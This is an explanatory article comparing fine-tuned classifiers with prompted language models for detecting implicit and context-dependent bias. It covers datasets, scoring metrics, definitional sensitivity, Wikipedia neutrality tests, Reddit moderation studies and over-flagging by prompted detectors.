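# Fine-Tuning versus Prompting for Detecting Implicit and Context-Dependent Bias

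## What a bias detector must decide, and two ways to build one

A bias detector is a system that takes a text and reports whether it is biased, and sometimes against whom. Early detectors looked for words on a list or other features that researchers had picked by hand. Most detectors today use language models, and engineers build them in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on texts that people have labelled as biased or unbiased. Prompting gives the model written instructions without changing the model itself. Either kind of detector can use the wording of a text to detect open abuse, but much prejudice and slant doesn't show in the wording, because the writer only implies it or because it is apparent only when compared with the rest of an article.

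Developers of language models use detectors to audit training data, because they collect more web text than any staff could read and reading it exposes people to harmful material. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names the EU's AI Act and policies in China, Singapore and Brazil among those that stress checks for bias in data. Social media platforms use detectors to find posts that break their rules. Keyword filters do this badly because hate groups write in code to get past them, as *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) points out. Social scientists use detectors to study the press. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues) describes a system in which language models annotate hundreds of news articles a day for political lean, tone and topic. Developers also run a related kind of detector,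 a guardrail model, on users' requests and a chatbot's answers to stop harmful ones.

Errors have different consequences in these jobs. A researcher who tracks a newspaper's slant over a year can tolerate individual errors if they are evenly distributed. A platform that deletes a harmless post silences someone, and Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) warn in *ToxiGen* that this happens to minorities in particular, because detectors tend to flag harmless sentences that mention them.

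Different jobs also need different kinds of answers. A moderator's queue may need only a yes or no. An auditor may want to know which groups a text targets. Majumdar and colleagues' detectors cover nine characteristics, including race, religion, age and disability, and roughly 12% of the biased texts in their collection target more than one. News researchers may want the exact words that are slanted, or a verdict on a whole article.

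### Four kinds of bias in a text

People disagree about what counts as bias, but four invented texts show differences that any definition has to deal with.

"Old people are useless and I can't stand them" is an example of explicit bias. The hostility and its target are both in the words, so a reader needs no other information to recognize it.

"The new surveyor is a woman, so we had one of the men check her measurements." No word here is hostile. The sentence makes sense only if the reader supplies the premise that women measure badly and recognises it as an old stereotype. If "a woman" were replaced with "left-handed", the remark would merely be odd. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Social Bias Frames* that people project most social bias through what they imply. ElSherief and colleagues' category of implicit hate includes implied stereotypes, but also irony, veiled threats and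 complaints that the majority is the real victim of racism.

In the sentence "The mayor caved in and handed the bus drivers a 4% raise," the slant lies in the word choice. A reader spots it by thinking of a plainer version, such as "The mayor agreed to a 4% raise." *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls this lexical bias. An editor can usually remove it by changing the words and keeping the meaning, without looking beyond the sentence.

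"The council approved Dana Reyes's plan for a new library on Tuesday. Reyes's brother owns a building firm." Both statements may be true, and neither contains a loaded word. The detail about the brother belongs in the story if his firm is bidding for the contract, but otherwise it is an insinuation. Fan and colleagues call this informational bias, where a writer includes tangential, speculative or background facts that sway readers' feelings about someone in the news. To judge it, a reader has to know the rest of the story, and often how other outlets reported it. Fan and colleagues' annotators settled doubtful cases by checking whether another outlet's report of the same event included the detail. If it did, the detail was probably relevant.

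The harder cases involve implicit or context-dependent bias. Implicit bias is prejudice or slant that a text implies without any slur or openly hostile word. Context-dependent bias can be judged only with information from outside the sentence, such as the rest of the article, the identity of the speaker or background knowledge. The two overlap, as in the surveyor and library examples. Context can also show that a text is not biased. *RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) describes comments whose writers object that someone else thinks all members of a group are criminals. Such a comment is not biased, although its last few words would be on their own.

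### Prompting and fine-tuning

To build a detector by prompting, an engineer writes a request to a general language model of the kind behind chatbots. The request describes the task, usually defines bias, includes the text to be judged and specifies the form of the answer. A short program then turns the model's reply into a label. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change. The request contains no labelled examples in zero-shot prompting and a handful in few-shot prompting. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a simple case in which the Media Bias Detector team gives a GPT model an article and a list of topics and asks which topic the article belongs to. A team can change what its detector looks for within hours by editing the request.

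Fine-tuning starts from labelled texts, typically thousands of them. The engineer often chooses an encoder such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, a fairly small model that turns text into a list of numbers and doesn't generate text, and attaches a classifier that maps those numbers to "biased" or "unbiased". Training goes through the labelled texts repeatedly, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to move the output closer to the labels. The engineer holds back some texts to decide when to stop and others for a final test. For example, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, set aside a fifth of their sentences for the test and trained for at most ten passes, stopping earlier if the score on the validation sentences stopped rising. Such a detector commonly receives no written definition of bias and gets one only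 indirectly, from the decisions of the people who labelled the texts.

Some systems fall between these two approaches. Majumdar and colleagues build few-shot prompts by searching a labelled collection for the examples most similar to the text being classified, so their prompted models draw on the same labelled data as their fine-tuned ones. Fahs and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only some small added matrices and the classifier. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) puts an instruction to classify the text as hate or no hate in front of every post, then fine-tunes models of up to 7 billion weights on these combined inputs.

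The term "zero-shot" can also mislead, because Fahs and colleagues use it for a method with no instructions. They take models already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compare how strongly a news sentence supports "This example is biased" and "This example is not biased". A poor result for that method is weak evidence about how a large chat model would perform with a page of definitions in its prompt.

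### How to score a detector

Suppose that annotators have labelled 100 texts and found 20 of them biased. A detector then sorts the same 100.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Unbiased | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that are biased, here 20%. Recall is the share of biased texts that the detector catches, 14 of 20, or 0.70. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 6 of 20, or 0.30; it always equals one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that it flags, 10 of 80, or 0.125. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased, 14 of 24, or 0.58.

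F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, and it stays close to the lower of the two. For the biased class, F1 is 0.64. For the unbiased class, precision is 70 in 76 and recall is 70 in 80, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.77, so it counts the small class as heavily as the large one. Fahs and colleagues average over biased and unbiased sentences, while Majumdar and colleagues average over their nine characteristics, so the macro-F1 scores from the two studies are not comparable.

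The same detector can produce very different figures depending on how common bias is. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. If 4% of posts are biased, a thousand posts contain 40 biased ones. The detector in the table would catch 28 of those and wrongly flag 120 others, so its precision would fall from 0.58 to 0.19 with both error rates unchanged. Research datasets tend to overrepresent biased text. About 70% of the texts that Majumdar and colleagues assembled are biased, and on such a collection a useless detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.82 for the biased class. On the 100 texts above, it would get 0.33. An F1 in the low 0.80s can therefore mean very little, and the false positive rate helps identify such cases because it is 1.0 for a detector that flags everything.

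All of these scores count the annotators' labels as correct. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. It is 1 when they agree on everything and about 0 when their labels might as well be random. Because alpha corrects for chance, a rare label can lower it even when raw agreement is high. Sap and colleagues' annotators, for example, agreed 94% of the time on whether a post's author belonged to the group the post targeted, but their alpha was only 0.17.

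### The datasets that recur

Eight English-language datasets turn up again and again in comparisons of the two methods.

- BABE, by Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, holds 3,700 sentences from US news articles on 12 controversial topics, which trained annotators labelled for biased wording.
- BASIL, by Fan and colleagues, holds 300 articles on 100 events, each event as Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post reported it, with 1,727 marked passages of lexical or informational bias.
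- SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus of Sap and colleagues, holds 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with labels for offensiveness and the targeted group and a written-out version of what the post implies.
- The Implicit Hate Corpus, by ElSherief and colleagues, consists mainly of tweets from US hate groups, sorted into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, with six main types of implicit hate.
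- ToxiGen, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, holds 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups that the language model GPT-3 wrote, half of them toxic and half benign; 98.2% contain no slur or swearword.
- RedditBias, by Barikeri and colleagues, holds nearly 11,900 Reddit comments that mention a group together with a stereotype about it, labelled for bias on religion, race, gender or sexual orientation.
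- StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, offers 16,995 short contexts, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation.
- CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, offers 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as an old person and a young one.

The labels in these datasets vary in reliability. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.65 for RedditBias and averaged 0.45 for SBIC. The BABE annotators reached 0.40 after weeks of training and discussion, while crowdworkers who had labelled 1,700 of the same sentences for an earlier dataset reached 0.21. For BASIL, two annotators marked passages separately, and before they discussed their differences, their markings overlapped with an F1 of 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, which is rarer. ToxiGen's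 labels come from the prompts used to generate its statements, so Cheremetiev and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues use only texts with human ratings.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also have the problem that they were designed to test language models, not detectors. Both check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version of a sentence than to the alternative. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, consider them unsuitable for detection without rework, partly because they lack neutral sentences that mention a group. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, found that benchmarks of this type often fail to make clear what they measure. Majumdar and colleagues use both anyway. They keep only the more biased sentence of each CrowS-Pairs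 pair, since the other may be biased too, and join each StereoSet context to its stereotyped continuation. A detector's score on such items shows how well it recognises stereotypes that US crowdworkers wrote on request, which differ from the posts and articles it would have to classify in use.

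## How each method is told what counts as bias

Suppose a newspaper wants its detector to stop flagging articles that quote a politician's insult and attribute it. With a prompted model, an editor can add a sentence to the definition of bias in the prompt. A fine-tuned encoder usually doesn't take a written definition, so the team has to relabel the affected examples, retrain the model and hope the examples make the distinction clear.

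OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier learns a policy from labels alone, by detecting whatever the texts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. OpenAI was promoting an alternative, models trained to follow any policy a developer supplies, but its account of ordinary classifiers is accurate.

Parts of a dataset's definition may not carry over into its labels or the model trained on them. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) checked six hate speech datasets for this problem in *DefVerify*. They broke each dataset's definition into parts, such as which groups it protects and whether it covers dominant groups like men or white people. Then they fine-tuned encoders on each dataset and tested them on short, obvious sentences, expecting at least 80% accuracy on anything the definition included. The models often fell short. One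 dataset's definition covers incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults to groups, but models trained on it did well only on violence. Another explicitly covers dominant groups, but models trained on it missed much of the hate against them. The test sentences were too plain for subtlety to explain these failures. An engineer who picks a training set by reading its definition may therefore get a model that doesn't detect what the definition describes.

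A prompted model receives the definition of bias, but it also has associations from its earlier training and may apply the definition differently from the people who wrote it.

### What happens when the definition changes

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, measured how much the definition matters by changing only the definition and keeping the articles the same. For each of four categories of media bias, they took three concepts from the research literature and wrote a short and a long definition of each, for a total of 24 definitions. They use "context bias" to mean slant in how an article selects and balances information, which is narrower than context-dependent bias as defined earlier.

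In one study, 354 US residents each read six of 300 news articles. Each person received one randomly chosen definition for each category of bias and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that the article contained that kind of bias. This produced 8,496 ratings. Four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) rated every article under every definition, producing another 28,800 ratings.

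The table shows the largest difference in average rating between any two concepts in a category, and how much people with the same definition agreed.

| Category | The three concepts | Largest shift, people | Largest shift, GPT-4o | Agreement between people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Loaded words; grammar that hides who acted; demeaning labels | 0.84 | 1.47 | 0.17 |
| Gender | Who appears as an expert; stereotyped traits; irrelevant personal detail | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
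| Political | Favourable or hostile evaluation; choice of issues; framing | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Context | Omitted facts; unequal treatment of sources; needless emotional detail | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Someone using the first definition of linguistic bias looks for phrases like "crushed a mob" where "dispersed the crowd" would do, while someone using the second looks for sentences that mention a benefit cut without naming the minister who made it. People gave the highest ratings when looking for loaded words and the lowest when looking for demeaning labels.

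Some of this is unsurprising, because Wessel and colleagues chose very different concepts. An article can be full of loaded verbs and contain no demeaning label, so a careful reader should rate it differently under the two definitions. But researchers use one name for all three. An earlier review of 115 media bias datasets, which Wessel and colleagues cite, found that most rely on varying and often unstated definitions. Two datasets labelled for "linguistic bias" may therefore record different things, which may help explain why detectors trained on BABE do worse on BASIL.

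Lengthening a definition mattered much less. The long versions added explanation and gave three examples instead of one, but they reliably changed people's average ratings only for linguistic bias, by about a quarter of a point. This suggests that restating a concept at greater length is of little use. The long versions deliberately left out borderline cases and counterexamples, so including those might still help.

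Changing the definition moved the models' ratings more than people's in almost every comparison. The exception was Llama on gender bias, because it rated nearly every article close to 1 under every definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people partly apply their own general idea of bias whatever the definition says, while models follow the wording more literally. If they are right, a literal reading helps a team that has written down exactly what it wants. But if a team wants to detect gender bias in general and gives the model a definition about who gets quoted as an expert, the model may miss stereotypes that a person would have flagged.

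Agreement between people was low even when they shared a definition. About 15% of the combinations of article, category and definition had ratings from two or more people, and across these alpha was 0.39. This figure probably overstates agreement in the three weaker categories, because people rated gender bias low and context bias high on average, and pooling the categories counts this shared pattern as agreement. Changing a definition therefore shifts average ratings over many articles, but a single article's rating still depends heavily on who reads it.

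GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other far more closely than with people. Their ratings of the same articles correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the category, compared with 0.26 to 0.51 between models and people. Part of that gap must come from noise in the human ratings, which weakens any correlation with them. But random noise doesn't explain why the models also gave lower ratings, averaging between 2.09 and 2.45 compared with 3.11 for people. A team that checks one model's labels against another's could find strong agreement even if both are far from what readers think. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it wouldn't help the team spot the problem.

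For prompting, Wessel and colleagues recommend running at least two conceptually different definitions and reporting how much the results change. This is easy to do because a model can rate a whole collection again under a new definition. Results from labelled data also depend on how bias was defined, but the definition is harder to change because the annotators' concept is fixed in the labels. A detector trained on those labels reproduces that concept even if nobody published the definition.

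### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia is a good place to test whether a model can apply a written rule as a community does, because its neutrality policy is public and its editors apply it every day. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that the policy concerns both tone and the weight an article gives to each viewpoint. The policy does not aim for equal treatment, so an article about the Earth should not give much room to the belief that it is flat. The word "dictator" may be slanted in one article and a fair summary of reliable sources in another. Editors also apply the policy differently across language editions and topics.

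*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested only for biased tone, using three models that are now old, ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The models judged 300 edits. A Wikipedia editor had flagged half of them as biased, and the other half were neutral rewrites. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, some added the main principles of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and some gave more detail on biased language. Each prompt was tested with and without ten labelled examples.

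The models averaged 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 reached 63% when given the policy and no examples. The best result, 64% on a small held-out set of edits, came from a prompt with 20 worked examples whose reasoning the model had generated itself. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any of the three models, and supplying the policy did little to bring their verdicts closer to the editors'.

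ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium also erred in opposite directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the edits biased, although only half were. Mistral-Medium leaned towards calling edits neutral, and GPT-4 erred about equally in both directions. Since the edits and prompts were the same, the difference must come from the models. A researcher using them to estimate how much of Wikipedia is slanted would get very different estimates depending on the model.

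The models usually caught biased edits that contained a strongly subjective word, such as "brilliant", and often missed those that didn't. Such words also led them to flag some sentences wrongly, including one that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

The 64% looks better when compared with the results of fine-tuning. *TSM-Bench* (2026) reports that RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 150,000 pairs of biased and neutralised English sentences from Wikipedia, classified 73% of test sentences correctly. On paragraphs, with far fewer examples, it was correct 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the data came from a different selection of edits, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the labels. Ashkinaze and colleagues' labels record one editor's decision at one time, and the models had to judge each edit without the rest of the article.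 For example, one sentence labelled as biased only describes how far people can see across Illinois and Lake Michigan on a clear day.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, ran a smaller test on promotional language, which editors call "peacock" wording. Its *Detecting Peacock behavior with LLMs* compares both methods on the same 522 cases, half of them promotional. The best prompted model, Aya23, had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.24, which works out to about 52% accuracy. A fine-tuned BERT, an older encoder, had 0.72 and 0.40, or about 62% accuracy. Neither model met both of the foundation's targets, which were precision above 0.70 and recall above 0.50. More training did not solve the problem, as four later models listed in the foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025) classified between 53% and 62% of articles correctly.

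Results for current models come from related tasks. *BAIT* (2026) tested six recent models on identifying which cognitive biases a news article might trigger in its readers. Without examples, their F1 over all decisions ranged from 0.45 for DeepSeek-V4 to 0.62 for Grok 4.5. With ten examples, all six reached 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.745 between the two human annotators. Recent models still differ when they have only instructions, but examples help them much more than they helped the models of early 2024.

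*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several models rate the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. The models' direct agreement was only 34% on Wikipedia articles and 14% on Grokipedia's. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) studied another Wikipedia rule, on which statements need a citation, and found that small fine-tuned models could match larger ones. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work at the Wikimedia Foundation, consider fine-tuned classifiers a good fit for judging tone on Wikipedia and urge caution with general language models.

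### What accuracy means when annotators disagree

Whether a text has a correct label depends partly on what the annotators were asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which collects annotators' own opinions, from prescriptive labelling, which has them apply one rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how readers perceive slant needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing a policy needs prescriptive ones. The paper argues that many datasets are neither, because their creators left room for opinion without meaning to study it.

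Röttger and colleagues showed the difference by having 60 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, in three groups of 20. The first group went by their personal feelings. The second applied criteria from detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance.

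| Group | Pairs in agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than no definition. This fits with Wessel and colleagues' low agreement, since even their long definitions were brief explanations with examples, not a full rulebook. High agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines were fair or set the threshold for bias where the people affected would want it.

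When annotators disagree on prescriptive labels, either someone made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the team can correct the label or rewrite the rule. Accuracy is then clearly defined as the share of texts on which the detector applies the rule correctly. With descriptive labels, two people who disagree may both be reporting their views accurately, but treating the majority's view as correct counts the minority's as an error.

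Disagreement between readers limits how well a detector can score. Suppose 70% of readers consider a sentence biased, and the test label comes from one reader picked at random. A detector that answers "biased" will match the label 70% of the time, and no detector can do better without knowing who the reader was. Two random readers agree less often, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A detector can therefore score above the agreement between two people by consistently giving the majority's answer, without having better judgement than they do. The 0.745 between annotators in *BAIT* is a useful comparison for the models, but not an upper limit on their scores.

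If the aim is to describe opinion, a better detector would estimate the share of readers who object, and researchers could check that estimate against a larger sample. This requires many more annotators than most datasets have, and researchers must decide whose opinions count. In a separate experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, crowdworkers judged GPT-4's neutral rewrites more neutral than those of Wikipedia editors about 70% of the time. GPT-4's smoother prose may have swayed them. Still, a model that is inaccurate by the editors' standard might be more accurate by the readers' standard.

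### Learning what nobody wrote down

Disagreement among annotators limits both methods because it adds noise to the labels used to score them. Fine-tuning may still have an advantage, because moderators and editors develop habits that their written rules don't mention, such as tolerating sarcasm between regular members. A model trained on thousands of their past decisions can pick up these habits even if nobody thought to describe them in a prompt.

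The best evidence for this comes from general moderation on Reddit, where volunteers enforce each community's rules. *Watch Your Language* (2023) gave prompted models the written rules of 95 communities, and Ashkinaze and colleagues put the accuracy of that approach at 64%. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning with prompting in 15 communities. Every model received the comment, the comment before it and the community's rules. The fine-tuned models had also trained on 8,000 of that community's past decisions. The two best fine-tuned models, with 9 and 12 billion weights, matched the moderators about 77% of the time on average, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Adding two or four random examples to the prompt barely helped GPT-4o.

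The prompted models produced fewer false positives, with precision about 8 points higher, but their recall was 22 points lower. This might only mean that they had a higher threshold for flagging anything. Zhan and colleagues partly addressed this in two communities with a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, and the fine-tuned model still did better.

The study doesn't establish what the fine-tuned models had learned, though. The moderators made their decisions in 2016 and 2017, but the researchers fetched the rules from Reddit when they did their own study. The prompts may therefore have contained rules the moderators weren't using, and some of the advantage of training could come from learning the old written rules. Moderators' decisions can also be inconsistent. In one debating community, the fine-tuned models removed some comments that moderators had left up, even though the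 moderators had removed almost identical ones. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models were right and the moderators had probably missed these comments.

Labelled examples in a prompt can also capture some of a community's unwritten practice, as training does. They did little for the models of 2024, but in *BAIT* ten examples raised DeepSeek-V4's score by 22.5 points per article. Three examples were too few for most of the models. Ten cases can't cover every habit of a large community, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading models. A new community with a few dozen past decisions can't train such a classifier, but it can write down its rules, put its most instructive decisions in the prompt and add to both as disputes arise.

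## How prompting works as a detector, and how it goes wrong

The simplest prompt is a question followed by the text to be judged. Engineers add more when the answers to that question turn out to be wrong or unusable. The sentence about the surveyor, "The new surveyor is a woman, so we had one of the men check her measurements," makes a good test case because the model has to supply the stereotype itself. A prompt for it might grow like this:

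| Part | What the engineer adds |
|---|---|
| Bare question | Is this text biased? |
| Definition | A text is biased if it states or implies that people are worse at something because of the group they belong to. A text that only reports or criticises such a view is not biased. |
| Fixed example | "The new surveyor is a trainee, so we had a senior colleague check her measurements." Not biased. |
| Retrieved example | "A girl did the wiring, so get it inspected." Biased. |
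| Reasoning | First write down what a reader must believe for the text to make sense. |
| Output format | End with a line that contains only BIASED or UNBIASED. |

### From a bare question to labelled examples

A bare question leaves the meaning of "biased" up to the model. The model may well flag the surveyor sentence, but the engineer can't predict whether it will also flag a news report that quotes the sentence. A definition sets a standard and can list exceptions. There is less evidence that it makes verdicts more accurate, and Wikipedia's policy hardly helped the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested.

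Labelled examples show the model which sentences count as biased. The trainee sentence has almost the same form as the surveyor sentence but isn't biased, because inexperience is a fair reason to check someone's work. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts for four models on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Examples raised all four scores. Claude 3 Haiku rose from 16 to 72 points out of 100 and Llama 3 8B from 37 to 73, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which had started above 70, gained about three points each. A score as low as 16 can come from a model that hardly ever flags anything, or from replies that the program can't convert into a label. Examples can fix both problems without making the model better at recognising hate speech.

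*The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) reviewed twelve studies that used language models to label data. Among those that compared zero-shot with few-shot prompts, results were mixed on whether examples help, and in one study they made performance worse. These findings may no longer hold, since ten examples greatly helped the much newer models in *BAIT*.

### Retrieving examples by similarity

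Fixed examples often have little to do with the text at hand. A post about immigration, for instance, tells the model little about surveyors. Retrieval picks new examples for each text from a collection that people have already labelled:

1. An encoder converts every labelled text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores them.
2. When a new text arrives, the same encoder converts it too.
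3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the new vector and each stored one, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
4. The program ranks the labelled texts by this score and inserts the top k, with their labels, into the prompt.

An older method, BM25, needs no vectors. It scores texts by the words they share, and rare words count for more.

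Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, compared BM25 with the vector method on the Implicit Hate Corpus, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With eight examples, BM25 reached a macro-F1 of 73.8 and the vector method 72.3. Kim and Lee had expected BM25 to do better because hate speech detection is so sensitive to particular words, but the gap is small and they tested only one encoder.

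Word matching is weak because two posts can share a slur or a group's name and mean opposite things. Kim and Lee therefore tried putting examples about the same target group first, then examples about similar groups, and using BM25 to fill any remaining places. This did no better on its own. Their final system, ARIIHA, starts with the group-matched examples and swaps them for word-matched ones if the group-matched examples have low BM25 scores and the model has based its verdict on a quoted phrase of one to three words. Checking the quoted phrase requires a first verdict, so some posts go through the model twice.

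| Examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 | Recall on hateful posts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 76.0% | 34.0% |
| Eight at random | 70.5 | 75.7% | 32.1% |
| Eight by shared words | 73.8 | 74.7% | 25.6% |
| Eight by target group | 73.4 | 73.4% | 25.3% |
| Eight by the adaptive method | 76.8 | 77.7% | 22.6% |

Retrieval helped mainly by reducing false alarms, while recall hardly changed. Retrieving a post about the same group that is labelled harmless presumably makes the model less likely to flag a post just for naming that group. The model still missed subtle hostility. For example, it treated "I have even less sympathy for refugees now" as a harmless personal opinion, though the corpus labels it as hate.

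These gains depend on labelled data. Kim and Lee retrieved from the corpus's entire training set and used a further labelled set to choose the similarity threshold. A team with that many labels could also fine-tune a model. The best fine-tuned model in their comparison, Flan-T5 large, still outperformed ARIIHA, with an F1 of 76.7 for hateful posts compared with 72.7.

### Written-out reasoning and the answer format

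Chain-of-thought prompting has had mixed results on implied bias, though it should suit the task because the model can write down the missing premise, that women measure badly, before it judges the sentence. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) compared five prompt formats on Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with six labelled examples in each prompt. Asking for an explanation gave Llama-2 a better balance between misses and false alarms than the other formats. In Kim and Lee's tests, however, a chain-of-thought prompt produced the lowest F1 of all the formats for hateful posts, at 42.

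Zhang and colleagues' prompt is a poor test of the idea because it had the model give its verdict before its explanation. A language model generates text in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't change it. The prompt in the first table therefore puts the reasoning first.

Models' explanations are also an unreliable guide to why they flagged a comment. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, prompted GPT models to explain their false alarms and got generic replies, for example that the writer of "Can you read?" probably meant to belittle someone. But the prompt assumed that the comment was toxic, which encourages replies that justify the verdict.

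A fixed output format lets a program turn replies into labels, but the format also affects the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues had Mixtral choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", it flagged every post in their SBIC sample, hateful or not. With the same prompt, it missed 84% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and raised no false alarms. Testing the prompt on only one of these datasets would have been badly misleading.

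In Kim and Lee's comparison, a fill-in-the-blank format had the highest F1 for hateful posts, 66, compared with 44 for a plain yes-or-no question. But its accuracy was lower, 65% compared with 69%. The change in format probably made the model flag more posts without making it better at distinguishing hateful posts from others.

### Over-flagging

The best-documented failure of prompted detectors is that they flag harmless text, especially text that mentions a minority or a sensitive topic. Zhang and colleagues measured this on samples that were half hateful, after removing posts with swearwords. On such a sample the false positive rate equals recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision, which gives these ranges for the Implicit Hate Corpus:

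| Model | Lowest false positive rate of the five formats | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 63% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51% | 99% |

The F1 score hid how often Llama-2 flagged harmless posts. Its best F1, 0.72, came from the format with which it flagged 63% of them. When half the posts in a sample are hateful, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the groups and topics that harmless posts mention, as in a headline about vandals who targeted a Black woman's home in Maryland. They point out that the models did not over-flag in the same way on ToxiGen, where harmless sentences seldom mention both a minority and a sensitive topic. This is some evidence for their explanation, but ToxiGen also differs in other ways. A language model wrote its sentences, and the sample had only 260 of them.

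Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found an even more extreme case, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat called over 90% of unbiased cases biased. They showed models short scenarios from the BBQ question set, each with an answer, and asked whether the scenario and answer contained bias of a given type. In one scenario, a woman and a man have both missed a lot of work, and the question is whose job is suffering because of family obligations. Answering "the woman" is biased, because nothing in the scenario supports it. A second version adds that the man's child has needed extra care, which makes "the man" correct rather than biased.

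On items about physical appearance, Llama-2's probability of answering yes was 99% for biased cases and 97% for unbiased ones, so its high accuracy on the biased cases is weak evidence that it can detect bias. The probabilities were also close for Mistral-7B (90% and 86%) and GPT-3.5 (89% and 79%).

The wording of the question affected how often GPT-3.5 flagged unbiased cases as biased. It flagged 86% of them when Yang and colleagues asked whether stereotypes had influenced the text, but 60% when they asked about "discriminatory language or assumptions". It flagged 89% of biased cases with either wording. A word like "stereotypes" may prompt a model to flag any text in which a stereotype could come up, even if the text contradicts it.

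Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, and two of the worst performers were small. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on harmless comments from news sites. Larger models generally raised fewer false alarms than smaller ones from the same group, and commercial models raised fewer than open ones. All eleven flagged harmless comments more often when they contained an offensive term. Comments without such terms were 3 to 21 times as common as those with them, depending on the dataset, so they made up about half of GPT-4o's false alarms across three datasets even though each was less likely to be flagged.

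To find out what else led the models to flag comments, Wang and colleagues had three of them imagine who might have written each short comment, and in what situation. The imagined situations involved politics, debate and conspiracy more for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly passed. Putting a topic cue before a comment also changed how often the models flagged it. When a comment comes with no context, the models' assumptions about its setting seem to affect whether they flag it.

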